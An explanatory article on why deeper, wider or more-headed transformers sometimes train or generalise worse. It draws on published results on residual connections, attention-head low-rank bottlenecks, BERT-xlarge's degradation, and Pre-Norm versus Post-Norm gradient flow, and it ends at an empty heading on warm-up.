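# Why deeper and wider transformers can train or generalise worse

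## Depth, width, heads and three ways a larger model can do worse

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into predictions. In most language models, it predicts the next token. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which start as random numbers. Training adjusts them in many small steps to lower a loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens and measured in units called nats.

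Developers can enlarge a transformer by adding layers or by lengthening the vector that stands for each token. Larger models usually predict better, but they can do worse for three broad reasons. The architecture may be unable to represent a good solution. Training may fail to find a good solution that the architecture can represent. Or training may find weights that fit the training data but do badly on new data.

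### Inside a transformer layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system, with a six-layer encoder for the source sentence and a six-layer decoder for the translation. Most language models since then have used a single stack of layers. A model's depth is the number of layers that a token passes through. Its width is the length of the vector that represents each token between layers, which was 512 in the 2017 base model.

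Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of each token visible to it and divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output for that token is the weighted average of the visible tokens' values, so the tokens whose keys best match the query contribute the most.

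A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works in a smaller space, whose dimension is the head size. Vaswani and colleagues divided a width of 512 among eight heads of size 64, then joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the result by one more matrix. Together, the eight heads take about as much computation as one full-size head. Adding heads at a fixed width also adds no parameters, so sixteen heads of size 32 have as many weights as eight heads of size 64.

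The feed-forward part works on each token separately. In the 2017 model, it expanded each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative numbers to zero, and reduced the result back to 512.

Each part adds its result to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. Given an input x, the part computes F(x) and outputs x + F(x). The running sum across layers is called the residual stream. To keep these sums at a workable scale, transformers also normalise vectors, which means shifting and rescaling each one so that its entries have mean zero and variance one, then applying a learned gain and offset. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition, which is called Post-Norm. Most later language models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the input of each part, as in x + F(Norm(x)). This leaves gradients, which are used in training to adjust each weight, a direct path back through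 the sum.

A short formula gives the approximate size of such a model. Write d for the width. The query, key and value matrices of one layer hold 3d² weights, and the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs holds another d². The two feed-forward matrices hold 4d² each if the inner vector is four times as long as the outer one. That makes 12d² per layer, and for the whole model Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used

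N ≈ 12 × depth × width²

A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 12 × 48 × 1,600² parameters, or 1.47 billion. The formula leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors, which would add about 80 million parameters for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Doubling the depth doubles N, while doubling the width quadruples it.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. This held when data were plentiful and training ran close to convergence, where further steps bring almost no gain. With a fixed dataset, adding parameters helped less, and they estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty.

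These regularities, known as scaling laws, led researchers to expect larger transformers to do better by default, given well-tuned training and enough data. But the laws are fitted curves that no theorem guarantees. As *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, researchers usually fit them while holding everything else constant, and the coefficients can change with the architecture and the range of sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local descriptions for the same reason. A larger model can therefore do worse without contradicting a scaling law, though the result still needs an explanation.

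### Why a deeper model should fit its training data at least as well

Reasoning alone can often rule out one explanation, that the larger model cannot represent the function the smaller one learned. We can build a 24-layer model from a trained 12-layer one by copying the trained layers and choosing weights for the other 12 that make them do nothing. In a Pre-Norm transformer, we can do this by setting the last matrix of each attention part and each feed-forward part to zero, along with any offsets. Every F(x) in the extra layers is then zero, so the residual stream passes through them unchanged and the 24-layer model makes exactly the same predictions as the 12-layer one.

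The extra layers in a deeper Post-Norm model still normalise their input, but this barely changes a vector that already has mean zero and variance one. The deeper model can therefore practically match the shallower one if we move the learned gain and offset of the last copied layer to the end of the stack. A wider model can also match a narrower one. If it is twice as wide, it can store every number twice and halve the weights applied to the copies, which leaves the mean, variance and predictions unchanged.

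The larger model can compute every function that the smaller one can. A model's expressiveness is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training ever finds that setting. The larger model is at least as expressive, so its lowest attainable training loss can't be higher than the smaller model's. If it still ends training with a higher training loss, this is an optimisation failure, because better weights existed and training didn't reach them.

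He, Zhang and colleagues made this argument about convolutional image networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), two years before the transformer. They made it because deeper networks had done worse in their experiments. They trained "plain" networks, which stack layers without adding the input back to the output, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The 56-layer network had higher training and test error than the 20-layer one. A 110-layer plain network got more than 60% of the images wrong.

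The same thing happened on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A plain 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the validation images, and a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54%. The gap is small, but the deeper network also had higher training error throughout the run, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

He and colleagues considered two possible explanations, vanishing gradients and too little training. Gradients vanish when they shrink towards zero on their way back through many layers, which leaves the early layers untrained. This seemed unlikely because the networks used batch normalisation and their gradients kept healthy sizes. Tripling the number of training steps still left the deeper network doing worse than the shallower one. The group conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, and left the cause for later work.

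The remedy was the residual connection, x + F(x), which transformers later adopted. A stack of plain layers can leave its input unchanged only by reproducing it through several nonlinear steps, which seems hard to learn with ordinary training. With a residual connection, the same layers only have to push F(x) to zero. The change added no parameters and reversed the order of the two ImageNet networks, with the 34-layer network now at 25.03% error and the 18-layer network at 27.88%.

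Networks with residual connections can still train worse as they get deeper. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison on simplified networks, with ten random initialisations of each. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in the plain networks and by about 1.5 in the residual ones. The deepest plain network trained only at a tenth of the others' learning rate, so some of its higher loss may come from slower progress over the same number of passes through the data.

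### Reading the training and validation loss

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, turned the three explanations into a sum. Write E for the average loss on new data, and compare four predictors:

- f\* is the best predictor of any kind.
- f_F is the best predictor that the architecture can express.
- f_n is the expressible predictor with the lowest loss on the n training examples.
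- f_T is the predictor that training actually returned.

The excess loss of the trained model then splits exactly:

E(f_T) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f_T) − E(f_n)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the model's limited expressiveness. The second is the estimation error, which comes from learning from a finite sample and includes overfitting. The third is the optimisation error. Enlarging the architecture reduces the approximation error and tends to increase the estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet did not say whether it generally increases or reduces the optimisation error, which is the source of the plain 56-layer network's poor performance.

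Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, keep the same three sources but measure the optimisation error on the training data, as the difference between the training loss the algorithm reached and the lowest one the architecture allows. This definition is useful for comparing model sizes. Nobody knows the lowest training loss a large transformer could reach, but by the nesting argument it is no higher than the loss a smaller nested model reached. If the smaller model finishes at a training loss of 2.9 nats and the larger one at 3.0, the larger model's optimisation error is at least 0.1 nats, and perhaps much more.

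In practice the diagnosis needs two measurements for each model: the training loss, and the validation loss on examples kept out of training.

| Larger model's training loss | Larger model's validation loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Optimisation failure, if the larger model could copy the smaller one |
| Equal or lower | Higher | Poorer generalisation, often overfitting |
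| Lower | Lower | The extra size helped: the smaller model lacked expressiveness or was harder to optimise |
| Higher | Lower | The larger model fits the training data less closely but generalises better |

The image networks also provide an example of the second row. With residual connections, He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network to a training error below 0.1%, about the same as that of a 110-layer network. Its test error was 7.93%, against 6.43% for the best of five runs of the shallower network. Those five runs averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The deeper network had 19.4 million parameters to fit to 50,000 images, and He and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting. The plain 56-layer network also did worse on new images than a shallower one, but for a different reason and with a different cure, so test error alone doesn't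 show why a deeper network does worse.

However, size alone doesn't predict overfitting. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the classical picture, in which the approximation error falls and the generalisation error rises as a network grows, and the best size minimises their sum. The book adds that networks much larger than this don't necessarily generalise badly, and that in some experiments the test error rises and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern called double descent.

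Two common practices in language-model training make training and validation losses harder to interpret. Many models are trained on each piece of text only once, so every batch is new, the training loss is already close to a validation loss, and there is little opportunity to overfit. If a larger nested model does worse in that setting, it most likely has an optimisation problem. Many models are also trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to discourage overfitting. Dropout inflates the recorded training loss, so a fair comparison requires measuring both models with it turned off.

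The gap between training and validation loss is also a poor measure of how much overfitting harms a model. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and compared each with a run on unrestricted data. The gap between test and training loss was much larger than the increase in test loss caused by the smaller dataset. A better sign of overfitting is validation loss that starts to rise while training loss keeps falling.

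### Comparisons that mislead

A loss curve can show that a larger model failed to train without showing that the failure was unavoidable. Quite often, the experimenter has unintentionally put the larger model at a disadvantage.

When a larger model does worse, the usual cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need a smaller learning rate to keep training from diverging. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested models of 8 to 24 layers whose width grew in proportion to their depth. The best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. Raising the rate from its best value to 0.020 also hurt larger models more, adding 0.023 nats to the loss at 8 layers and 0.098 at 20. Tuning the rate on the smallest model and reusing it for the others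 would therefore have made the benefit of size look smaller than it was. A correction for depth kept the best rate nearly constant, but it didn't lower the best loss by much, so a separate search at each size would have given nearly the same results.

Tuning the learning rate separately for each width may not be enough. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), wider transformers under standard settings did not always reach a lower training loss than narrower ones. At a width of 8,192, even with its best learning rate, a standard model did worse than an equally wide one whose initial weights and layer-by-layer learning rates followed a rule for scaling with width. Under that rule, training loss improved steadily as the models got wider, so the wide models were already expressive enough to do better.

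A larger model can also do worse than a smaller one because it was trained on too little data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters but was trained on four times as much data using the same amount of computation. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. The paper concluded that the large models of the time were badly undertrained, and that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. This led to a rule of thumb, restated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two.

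This doesn't mean that 280 billion parameters were too many in themselves. On a fixed budget of computation, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so it has less data to learn from and fewer chances to adjust its weights. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps, so the larger model tends to do better when both train for the same number of steps. Which model wins can therefore depend on whether an experiment fixes the computation or the number of tokens.

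A larger model can also do worse by chance. A random seed determines a model's initial weights and usually the order of its training data, and two runs that differ only in the seed end at different losses. Kaplan and colleagues put this variation at about 0.05 nats in a set of runs with a 3-million-parameter model. Under their scaling law, 20% more parameters should lower a loss of 3.0 by only about 0.04 nats, so with one run of each size, the larger model could easily end with the higher loss because of the seed alone. Large gaps between single runs are more reliable, but small ones require repeated runs to confirm.

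Experimenters commonly hold the width fixed when they add attention heads, which makes each head smaller. At a width of 512, going from 8 heads to 32 cuts the head size from 64 to 16. The nesting argument no longer applies, because a head of size 16 can't in general reproduce the scores of a head of size 64. A head scores pairs of tokens through the product of its query and key matrices, and the rank of that product (roughly, the number of independent features it can compare) is at most the head size. Several small heads together can't in general match the larger head either, because each applies its own softmax before the layer combines their outputs. If the loss goes up with more heads, a lack of expressiveness is again a possible cause.

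## Translation models with too many attention heads

The first published transformer did worse with too many attention heads. Vaswani and colleagues trained variants of their base model on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and compared them on a development set, a separate set of sentences used to choose settings. They reported perplexity and BLEU. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better, and a perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words the translations share with a human translation.

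### Heads and layers in the 2017 model

The first set of variants kept the width at 512 and the computation about constant, so more heads meant smaller heads.

| Heads | Head size | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 (base model) | 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

A single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 heads scored 0.4 below it. BLEU and perplexity rank the settings the same way, apart from a negligible difference in perplexity between 8 and 16 heads. But the 32-head model's loss was only 0.018 nats above the base model's. Kaplan and colleagues saw loss vary by 0.05 nats between random seeds, though in a much smaller model, so the drop at 32 heads, taken alone, could be due to chance.

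Another set of variants makes chance a less likely explanation. Vaswani and colleagues kept eight heads and shrank only the queries and keys, leaving the values at size 64. Perplexity rose from 4.92 to 5.01 with keys of size 32 and to 5.16 with keys of size 16, while BLEU fell to 25.4 and then 25.1. They concluded that working out which tokens match is not easy, and that a more sophisticated function than a dot product might do it better.

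Among models in the table with keys of the same size, those with more heads did better, although they also had 5 to 7 million more parameters. With keys of size 32, the model with 16 heads reached a perplexity of 4.91 and the one with 8 heads reached 5.01. With keys of size 16, the model with 32 heads reached 5.01 and the one with 8 heads reached 5.16. This suggests that the 32-head model did worse because its heads were small.

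The paper also varied the number of layers, with the same number in the encoder and the decoder.

| Layers in each stack | Parameters | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 million | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| 4 | 50 million | 5.19 | 25.3 |
| 6 (base model) | 65 million | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 8 | 80 million | 4.88 | 25.5 |

Going from six layers to eight improved perplexity slightly but lowered BLEU by 0.3. The two can diverge because perplexity measures the probability of each correct token, while BLEU depends on the whole translation that a search procedure assembles from those probabilities. Removing label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on tokens other than the correct one, also improved the base model's perplexity, from 4.92 to 4.67, but lowered its BLEU from 25.8 to 25.3. The eight-layer model is poor evidence that extra depth harmed training, because its loss was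 slightly lower than the six-layer model's and both differences are small enough to be chance.

### The low-rank bottleneck

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, explained why small heads might hurt. For a sequence of n tokens and a head of size k, stack the queries into an n × k matrix Q and the keys into an n × k matrix K. The attention scores before the softmax are then

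S = QKᵀ / √k

This is an n × n matrix with one score for every pair of tokens. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed k, because every row is a combination of the same k rows of Kᵀ.

In a model of width 512 with a sequence of 128 tokens, each head computes 128 × 128 = 16,384 scores. With eight heads, the head size k is 64, so the score matrix has rank at most 64. With 32 heads, k is 16 and the rank is at most 16. An n × n matrix of rank k has k(2n − k) degrees of freedom, which is 12,288 for k = 64 and 3,840 for k = 16. Each of the 32 heads can therefore produce a much smaller range of attention patterns than each of the eight.

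The softmax does little to lift this restriction. To produce a table of attention weights P, the scores must equal the logarithm of P plus a constant for each row, since adding a constant to a whole row leaves its softmax unchanged. These constants can change the rank by at most one, so a head of size 16 can reproduce P exactly only if the logarithm of P has rank 17 or less.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that a head at least as large as the number of tokens can produce any table of positive attention weights, if the tokens' vectors are linearly independent. They also proved that smaller heads cannot produce some tables. Their example has two tokens, represented by the numbers 1 and 0, and a head of size one. The second token's query is always zero, so both of its scores are zero and it gives each token a weight of one half, whatever the weight matrices are.

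The theorem concerns exact attention weights on a single sequence, and a small head can often come close enough. Even a head of size two could place its keys around a circle and point each query at the matching key. With very large query and key weights, each token could then attend almost entirely to any one other token. But a small head can't, in general, set a detailed mixture of attention weights for every token.

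Many small heads may be a poor substitute for one that is large enough. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna that the number of heads needed for a nearest-neighbour task grows exponentially if the rank of each head is too low for the task.

The bottleneck can't fully explain the 2017 results. At a width of 512, only models with four heads or fewer have heads of size 128 or more, yet models with 8 and 16 heads did better than the model with four. The explanation fits the results better if the sentences are shorter. For a sentence of 30 tokens, 16 heads of size 32 are large enough to avoid the bottleneck, but 32 heads of size 16 are not.

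### Adding heads without shrinking them

To test their explanation, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the large version of BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. Their three models had 8, 16 and 32 heads, but all had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 336 million parameters. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, F1 scores (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) were 90.89 with 8 heads, 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 85.0% with 8 heads to 84.5% with 16 and 84.4% with 32. Most of the training used sequences of 128 tokens, so the eight-head model, with heads of size 128, was the only one without a bottleneck at that length.

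They then made the head size independent of the width. These models had 24 layers and a width of only 512, and each head had size 128 regardless of the number of heads.

| Heads of size 128 | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 168 million | 89.6 | 83.5% |
| 12 | 193 million | 90.25 | 84.2% |
| 16 | 218 million | 90.43 | 83.9% |
| 32 | 319 million | 90.95 | 84.9% |

The SQuAD score now rose with every increase in the number of heads, and MNLI accuracy rose overall with a small dip at 16 heads. With 32 heads, the model matched the best BERT model of twice its width. But every added head also added parameters, which alone could have produced the gains.

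Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained six-layer language models with a width of 256 on about a billion words. Performance improved steadily as they added heads of a fixed size of 32. In the comparison models, each head shrank as the number of heads grew, and wider feed-forward layers kept the parameter counts equal. Those models got worse beyond 16 heads. Extra parameters therefore don't explain the advantage of fixed-size heads, and neither do the training settings, which the group did not tune for them. The most likely limit in the comparison models was how much each small head could express.

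The results don't support a sharp threshold where head size equals sequence length, though. Adding heads of size 32 still helped language models that read up to 256 tokens at a time. In the BERT experiments, doubling the size of eight heads from 128 to 256 raised the SQuAD score from 89.6 to 90.33. Doubling the number of heads instead, for the same number of parameters, raised it to 90.43. The difference between the two gains is within the variation between runs, so the combined size of the heads may matter more than whether each head reaches full rank.

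### How many heads a task needs

Too few heads can also limit what a model computes, as the one-head translation model suggests. Yu and colleagues studied tasks in which a model must find several separate features of a sequence and combine them, such as adding the largest number in a list to the smallest. They call the number of features, two in this example, the task's intrinsic dimension, D.

With D heads, each can specialise in one feature, and the number of parameters needed for an error of ε grows only as a fixed power of 1/ε, whatever the length of the sequence. With fewer heads, at least one must handle several features, and the feed-forward part has to disentangle them. For a single-layer transformer with s heads of size n and a sequence of T tokens, Yu and colleagues proved that the number of parameters then grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^k, where

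k = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1) − 1

Suppose a task has four features, and a model with three heads of size two reads 1,024 tokens. Then k is 24, and each halving of the error multiplies this lower bound by 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. With heads of size 64, k is only about 0.28. The theorem therefore guarantees a severe penalty for having one head too few when heads are tiny and sequences are long, but only a small one at ordinary head sizes.

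Yu and colleagues trained single-layer models to add up four maxima over sequences of 8 to 128 tokens. Error fell as they added heads and levelled off at four. With fewer than four heads, longer sequences gave higher errors. They saw similar transitions at about 12 heads in a text-retrieval task and about 10 in image classification. Those two tasks are weaker tests of the theory because their intrinsic dimension is not known independently. These results concern the harm from too few heads, so they do not explain the decline at 32 heads.

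In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) studied what happens when a model has more heads than its task needs. They used artificial sequences in which each token depends on the one a fixed number of steps earlier. This distance, the lag, varies between sequences, and the model must infer it from the tokens so far. They worked out by hand how a three-layer transformer can do this. The first layer measures how well each possible lag explains each token, the second collects this evidence from the whole sequence, and the third copies the token at the best-supported lag. When the possible lags are consecutive numbers, the second layer needs one head per lag to use all the evidence.

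Transformers trained on five possible lags behaved much as expected from the construction. Performance improved as the second layer gained heads, came close to the best possible at five, and then stayed flat. In a simpler version with three lags, two layers were too few, and using more than three layers brought no further gain. But trained models with a single head did better than the hand-built one-head version.

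Extra heads harmed the translation model but did no harm in this experiment. One difference is that D'Angelo and colleagues kept the queries and keys at 32 numbers instead of shrinking them as they added heads. They also generated new sequences at every training step, so there was no fixed dataset to overfit. Extra heads therefore aren't harmful in themselves, at least on a task this simple.

### Redundant heads and difficult training

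Trained models often have heads that contribute little. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a large English-to-French transformer with 16 heads per layer and switched off the 96 self-attention heads of its encoder one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. Most layers could work with a single head if the rest of the model stayed intact. The exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by more than 13 points.

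Removing heads throughout the model had a larger effect. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's contribution affected the loss, and removed the least important first. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from a BERT model without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when they removed more.

A model with fewer heads might not have trained as well, because some heads that were dispensable at the end of training may have been useful earlier. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that nearly all heads mattered about equally in the first two passes through the data, but from the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the BLEU score. When the width is fixed, though, a redundant head takes up dimensions that other heads could have used.

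An, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Repulsive Attention*, tried to derive the best number of heads from a theory of random sampling. They treat each head as one sample from a probability distribution over possible attention weights. With M heads and an initial step size of ε, the error is roughly proportional to

1/√M + M√ε + a term that does not depend on M

More samples reduce the first term by approximating the distribution better, but they increase the second because each sample adds numerical error. If we set the constants to one, the best number of heads is (4ε)^(−1/3), or about 14 for ε = 0.0001 and 6 for ε = 0.001. The real constants are unknown, so An and colleagues recommend choosing the number by experiment. In their experiments, the best number was about 20 for a sentence classifier and about four for a small translation transformer.

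The bound offers little support for a general law. It applies to a special training method that pushes heads apart, and the low-rank bottleneck would also produce a curve with a minimum if the heads shrank as their number grew. The training method itself is more informative, because it raised the BLEU score of a standard base transformer from 27.3 to 28.4 without adding parameters. The architecture could already express the better solution, so ordinary training had left some of its heads' capacity unused.

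Multiple heads may also make a model easier to train. In *Multi-head or Single-head?*, Liu, Liu and Han (2021) rearranged a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers and eight heads per layer into one with 48 layers in each stack and one head per layer. The total number of heads, the size of each head and the number of parameters stayed about the same. The deeper model failed to train with ordinary initial weights, but with an initialisation called Admin it reached 28.40 BLEU, against 27.90 for the shallower model.

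Liu and colleagues concluded that multiple heads mainly help by stabilising training, because heads working in parallel allow a shallower model. Similarly, a 384-layer version of BERT-large with one head per layer needed Admin to train, but then scored 87.7% on MNLI, against 86.3% for the 24-layer original. However, the deep single-head translation model took about twice as long per training step. Head size stayed the same, so these comparisons don't test the low-rank bottleneck.

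Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey (2025), in *Leaner Transformers*, propose a different way in which heads could help training. They look at the condition number of the matrix formed by joining the heads' outputs, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value (the most and the least it can stretch a vector). A high ratio tends to slow gradient-based training. If the entries of this matrix were independent Gaussian random numbers, the ratio for N tokens and a total attention width D would be about

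(√D + √N) / (√D − √N)

For 128 tokens and a total width D of 512, the ratio is 3.0. Doubling the number of heads while keeping their size doubles D to 1,024 and lowers the ratio to about 2.1. But if the heads shrink to keep D at 512, the ratio stays at 3.0 however many heads there are. The theorem therefore neither conflicts with the 2017 decline nor favours many small heads over a few large ones. Real attention outputs are not independent random numbers, so the formula is at best a guide.

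Saratchandran and colleagues kept each head at size 64 in their experiments. When they increased the number of heads in a 12-layer image transformer from 2 to 18, the measured condition number fell and accuracy rose. Every eight-layer version with more than 12 heads beat the original model's 80.1% accuracy, using 61 to 67 million parameters instead of 87 million. Widening the feed-forward parts had much less effect and could not make up for the missing layers, so the number of parameters alone does not explain the gains. Better conditioning might explain them, but so might greater expressiveness, because adding heads also made the attention layers wider.

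Saratchandran and colleagues found that language models can make a similar trade of layers for heads. On a dataset of simple children's stories, a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer reached a validation loss of 2.47, while one with four layers and 16 heads per layer reached 2.41 with 28% fewer parameters. The 12-layer model has fewer heads in each layer, so it does not contain the smaller model as a special case, and its higher loss need not be an optimisation failure. Width may also limit how much depth is useful. The largest models in these experiments had about 200 million parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the trade still works at a billion parameters.

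## A BERT model that got worse when it was made wider

In 2019, the team that developed ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, doubled BERT-large's width and number of heads and got a much worse model. Doubling both keeps every head the same size, so the low-rank bottleneck can't explain the drop in quality. NVIDIA researchers successfully trained a model of the same shape that year after changing where its layers normalise their vectors.

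### Doubling the width of BERT-large

BERT-large has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads of size 64. BERT-xlarge also has 24 layers, but it has a width of 2,048 and 32 heads, which gives it nearly four times as many parameters. The ALBERT team trained both models and the smaller BERT-base for 125,000 steps on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then trained each model further on five language tests, including RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams in China.

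| Model | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy | RACE accuracy | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 million | 90.5 | 84.1% | 68.3% | 82.1 |
| BERT-large | 334 million | 92.4 | 85.8% | 73.8% | 85.1 |
| BERT-xlarge | 1.27 billion | 86.3 | 80.5% | 54.3% | 76.7 |

BERT-xlarge did worse on every test than BERT-base, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The ALBERT team concluded that a model of this size was harder to train, which makes this an optimisation failure. A lack of expressiveness can't be the reason, because a model twice as wide as another can match it. Overfitting is also unlikely, because the training curve showed no obvious sign of it, even though BERT-xlarge was less accurate at filling in hidden words in held-out text.

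To remedy this, they made all the layers use the same weights. Along with some smaller changes, this cut a model of the same depth and width to 60 million parameters, and the resulting model scored slightly better than BERT-large.

### The same shape with the normalisation moved

In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) kept separate weights in every layer but changed the order of operations, switching BERT from its original Post-Norm design to Pre-Norm. They trained three sizes with attention heads of size 64.

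| Parameters | Layers | Width | Validation perplexity | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy | RACE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 million | 24 | 1,024 | 1.58 | 94.2 | 89.7% | 83.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1.30 | 94.9 | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| 3.9 billion | 48 | 2,560 | 1.16 | 95.5 | 91.4% | 89.5% |

Every score improved as the models got larger, and the middle model has the same configuration as BERT-xlarge. The ALBERT team had responded to the degradation by removing about 95% of the parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues avoided the degradation without removing any parameters, so BERT-xlarge did not fail simply because it had too many. A change that shrinks a model can help for reasons other than the smaller size, such as making training more stable.

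However, the two sets of results don't isolate the effect of the reordering. Shoeybi and colleagues trained on a larger, more varied dataset and processed about four times as much text as the ALBERT team did in its comparison. They used a smaller batch and a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. They also divided the initial weights in the last matrix of each attention and feed-forward part by √(2N), where N is the number of layers. In a 24-layer model, this cuts those weights to about 14% of their usual size, which could itself make training more stable.

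These differences probably account for much of the improvement. Even the 336-million-parameter model scored 89.7% on MNLI, 3.9 points above the ALBERT team's BERT-large. The 10.4-point gap between the two 1.3-billion-parameter models therefore overstates the effect of the reordering.

Shoeybi and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the two orders directly at two smaller sizes. The original order worked well with 336 million parameters, but at 752 million, training was stable only with the new order. The new order also reached a lower training loss, as we would expect if the original order caused an optimisation failure. They reported no such comparison at 1.3 billion parameters, so we can't rule out that a lower learning rate would have fixed BERT-xlarge without either remedy.

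### How gradients reach the early layers

The two designs differ in how they pass gradients back through the model. Write xᵢ for a token's vector before part i, and count attention and feed-forward parts separately, so that a 24-layer model has 48 parts. The updates are

Post-Norm: xᵢ₊₁ = Norm(xᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ))

Pre-Norm: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Fᵢ(Norm(xᵢ))

A Pre-Norm model also normalises the vector once more after the last layer, just before making its prediction.

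Training works out gradients from the output backwards. To carry a gradient back past one part, it multiplies the gradient by the derivative of xᵢ₊₁ with respect to xᵢ. Let I be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and let F′ᵢ and Nᵢ be the derivatives of the part and of its normalisation. The derivative is then

Post-Norm: Nᵢ(I + F′ᵢ)

Pre-Norm: I + F′ᵢNᵢ

The gradient at an early layer is the gradient at the top of the stack multiplied by one of these factors for every part in between. If we multiply out the Pre-Norm factors, one of the terms is the identity I, so every layer receives a full copy of the gradient at the top, whatever the layers in between compute. In the Post-Norm product, every term contains the derivative of every normalisation in between, so no part of the gradient reaches an early layer without being multiplied by all of them.

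Layer normalisation multiplies the gradient by about √d / ‖v‖, where d is the width and ‖v‖ is the length of its input vector. If that vector is longer than √d, the gradient shrinks. Xiong, Yang and colleagues calculated these lengths in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) for a simplified transformer at the start of training, with random weights, one head per layer and uniform attention.

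In their Post-Norm model, the vector after a feed-forward part has an average squared length of 1.5d, so normalising it multiplies the gradient by about 0.82. After an attention part, the factor is between 0.71 and 1. Over 24 layers, the gradient along the route that skips every Fᵢ therefore shrinks to at most about 0.82²⁴ of its original size, or less than 1%. The terms that pass through the parts offset some of this loss, but the analysis still suggested that Post-Norm gradients would be large near the output and shrink towards the early layers. Xiong and colleagues measured this pattern in the feed-forward parts of a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers. In the Pre-Norm version, the gradients were about the same size in every layer.

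Pre-Norm gradients are also smaller near the output. Pre-Norm doesn't normalise the residual stream itself between layers, so the stream grows as each part adds to it. At the start of training, its average squared length after l layers is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. For 24 layers, that is 13d to 37d, so the final normalisation multiplies the gradient by a factor of 0.16 to 0.28.

For the last feed-forward matrix in a model with L layers, Xiong and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the size of the gradient is at most of the order of

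Post-Norm: d√(ln d)

Pre-Norm: d√(ln d / L)

These are upper bounds, so the actual gradients could have behaved differently. But when the group measured them in models with 6 to 14 layers per stack, the Post-Norm gradient stayed near 1.6 at every depth, while the Pre-Norm gradient fell as the models got deeper.

### Why Post-Norm needs warm-up

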